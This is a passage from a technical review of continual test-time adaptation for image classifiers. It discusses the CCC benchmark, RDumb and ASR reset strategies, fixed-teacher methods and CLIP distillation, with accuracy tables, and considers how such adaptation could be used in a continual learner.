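CCC applies two corruptions to every image and gradually shifts from one to the other. Severity runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. To move from motion blur to Gaussian noise, for example, the program weakens the blur or strengthens the noise one step at a time. It chooses each step to keep the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 as close as possible to a target. The target is about 34% for the Easy level, 17% for Medium and 2% for Hard. Because the difficulty stays steady, a fall in accuracy points to the adaptation method rather than a harder stretch of images. Press and colleagues classified more than 463 million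 corrupted images to calibrate the levels. Each level has nine runs, combining three speeds of change with three orders of corruptions.

The study compared existing methods with RDumb, which adapts by entropy minimisation and resets all the weights to their original values every 1,000 steps. RDumb uses the loss from ETA, a variant of Tent that skips uncertain images and those whose predictions resemble earlier ones. EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The first column of results comes from a shorter test, with 50,000 ImageNet images for each of the 15 corruptions at severity 5.

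| Method, with a ResNet-50 | Shorter test | CCC Easy | CCC Medium | CCC Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalisation statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA and ETA looked safe on the shorter test but collapsed on CCC. Test length probably also explains Tent's 37.5% on ImageNet-C in the survey, where the usual stream has 5,000 images per corruption. With 50,000 images per corruption, Tent did worse than no adaptation. Recomputing the statistics for each batch never led to collapse in these tests, because nothing carries over to the next batch.

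Resetting works because ETA learns quickly and its accuracy then declines slowly. On the four spare corruption types, it reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, a fifth of the 64,000 that RDumb processes between resets. The exact interval matters little unless resets are very frequent. On the same four types, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with one every 2,000, but only 42.1% with one every 125.

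Among established methods that update weights, only EATA scored higher than the unadapted ResNet-50 at every level. With a vision transformer on CCC Medium, however, EATA scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb. Resetting the model, as RDumb does, doesn't guarantee an improvement either. On CCC Hard, a Swin transformer scored 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb.

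### Timed resets and fixed teachers

A full reset throws away useful changes along with harmful ones. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, show that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset and takes time to recover. Their method, ASR, resets only when predictions start to concentrate on a few classes. It averages the class scores over a batch, turns them into probabilities $\hat{p}_k$, and computes

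$$C_t = \sum_k \hat{p}_k \log \hat{p}_k.$$

This is entropy with the sign reversed, so it approaches zero when one class dominates. ASR resets when $C_t$ rises above its own running average. It restores the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and includes more layers the further $C_t$ is above that average. A penalty then pulls important weights back towards values from earlier in the stream.

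They added both kinds of reset to ROID, a method that continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones.

| ROID on CCC | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resets | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| Full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings using a small part of CCC Hard, the level where its lead is largest, but ASR also led on the other two levels and on three other benchmarks. Resets at fixed intervals helped less when the corruptions lasted for random lengths of time. On one ordering of CCC Hard, they raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% on the standard version but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% on the version with random lengths.

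Sójka and colleagues keep the teacher's weights fixed and let only the student adapt. The student can still improve on its teacher because the two networks see different versions of each image. The next table shows accuracy averaged over five long streams, three with corruptions and two with changes of artistic style or image source. AdaContrast also uses a teacher, and it trains the student to produce similar features for different views of an image.

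| Method | Batches of 10 | Batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| New normalisation statistics | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Tent | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| CoTTA | 16.9 | 42.7 |
| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 42.1 | 45.1 |
| AdaContrast | 26.0 | 38.2 |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| RDumb | 46.2 | 53.3 |

Across four teacher methods, accuracy with an averaged teacher was at least a point below that of the unadapted network in 21 of 40 tests, compared with three when the teacher was fixed. These results conflict with the survey, which recommends teacher methods by default wherever there is enough memory. The survey's classification tables mostly come from a single pass through the corruptions, while Sójka and colleagues repeated the usual sequences 20 times.

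A fixed teacher also limits how much the student can learn. On the long ImageNet-C stream with batches of 64, fixing the teacher reduced CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. On average, CoTTA with a fixed teacher did no better than using new normalisation statistics without a teacher.

The teacher can also be a different model. In *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use CLIP, a frozen model trained on image and text pairs from the web. CLIP is weak on noise and blur, so they blend its predictions with the adapting network's and give more weight to whichever is more confident. They report beating CoTTA by 10.55% on ImageNet-C in less than half the time. CLIP would give a continual learner outside knowledge of classes it has not reached yet, so a fair comparison would give the other methods CLIP as well.

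### Using adaptation in a continual learner

All of these methods except TTACIL assume that the original model never changes. A continual learner has a new original model after every task, so the weights it resets to must change too. If it learns to recognize ships and then resets to its weights from before that task, it forgets how to recognize them. EATA's penalty has a similar problem because it needs estimates of how much each weight matters on the original training data. A learner without that data would have to compute the estimates from its replay buffer.

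Adaptation could also make the learner forget earlier tasks if it starts training on its next task from the adapted weights, because any accumulated errors would become permanent. It is safest to keep the trained weights unchanged, adapt a temporary copy, and discard the copy before training resumes. If only normalisation parameters are adapted, the copy can be tiny. TTACIL's 40,000 values would take up about 160 kilobytes.

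Accuracy on old classes may still fall between resets, because entropy minimisation strengthens whichever class is ahead, and that is often one of the newest. In the earlier example of the foggy bird, "truck" led "bird" by only 0.3, which gives "truck" a probability of 0.57. An entropy step raises that probability further. Over thousands of images, these steps could turn a mild bias into the loss of a class that the replay buffer had protected. The experiments on long streams used networks that had learned all their classes together, so they cannot show how large this effect is. Measuring it would require adapting a continual learner to a long corrupted stream after each task, then testing the adapted copy on clean images of every earlier class.

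**Small and mixed batches.** A camera may deliver one image at a time, and even ten images give a poor estimate of a feature's mean and variance. In tests by Sójka and colleagues, recomputing the statistics gained 10 points with batches of 64 but under 6 with batches of 10. Batches that mix conditions also cause errors. If a feature averages 0 in clear images and −2 in fog, a batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of −1, which is wrong for both. A run of similar frames, such as a minute of video showing only trucks, also skews the statistics, because they then partly reflect the class rather than the weather.

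Layer normalisation avoids these errors in the statistics because it normalises each image separately, so there are no batch statistics to re-estimate. The survey reports that Tent and new batch statistics both did worse than no adaptation on a transformer that labels driving scenes pixel by pixel. Adapting the learned scales and shifts can still help, as TTACIL shows, and TTACIL also works on single images. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet-R was 79.1% with a batch of one and 69.1% with a batch of 32, although larger batches were slightly better on VTAB.

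TTACIL takes 190 milliseconds to process a single image on an A100. A car at 60 miles per hour travels about 5 metres in that time, and the processor in a car is likely to be slower. Adapting only when the images change noticeably would save computation, but the system would have to detect the change without labels. For a network with batch normalisation, recomputing the normalisation statistics requires no gradient steps and takes the least computation.

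Adaptation also works well with augmentation. On CCC Medium, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 17.3%. Training it with AugMix raised this to 27.9%, and adapting the ordinary network with RDumb raised it to 38.9%. Combining the two raised it to 47.0%, a gain close to the sum of the separate gains. Since augmentation adds no delay when the model is in use and cannot drift after deployment, a continual learner can start with it and add adaptation where the delay is acceptable.
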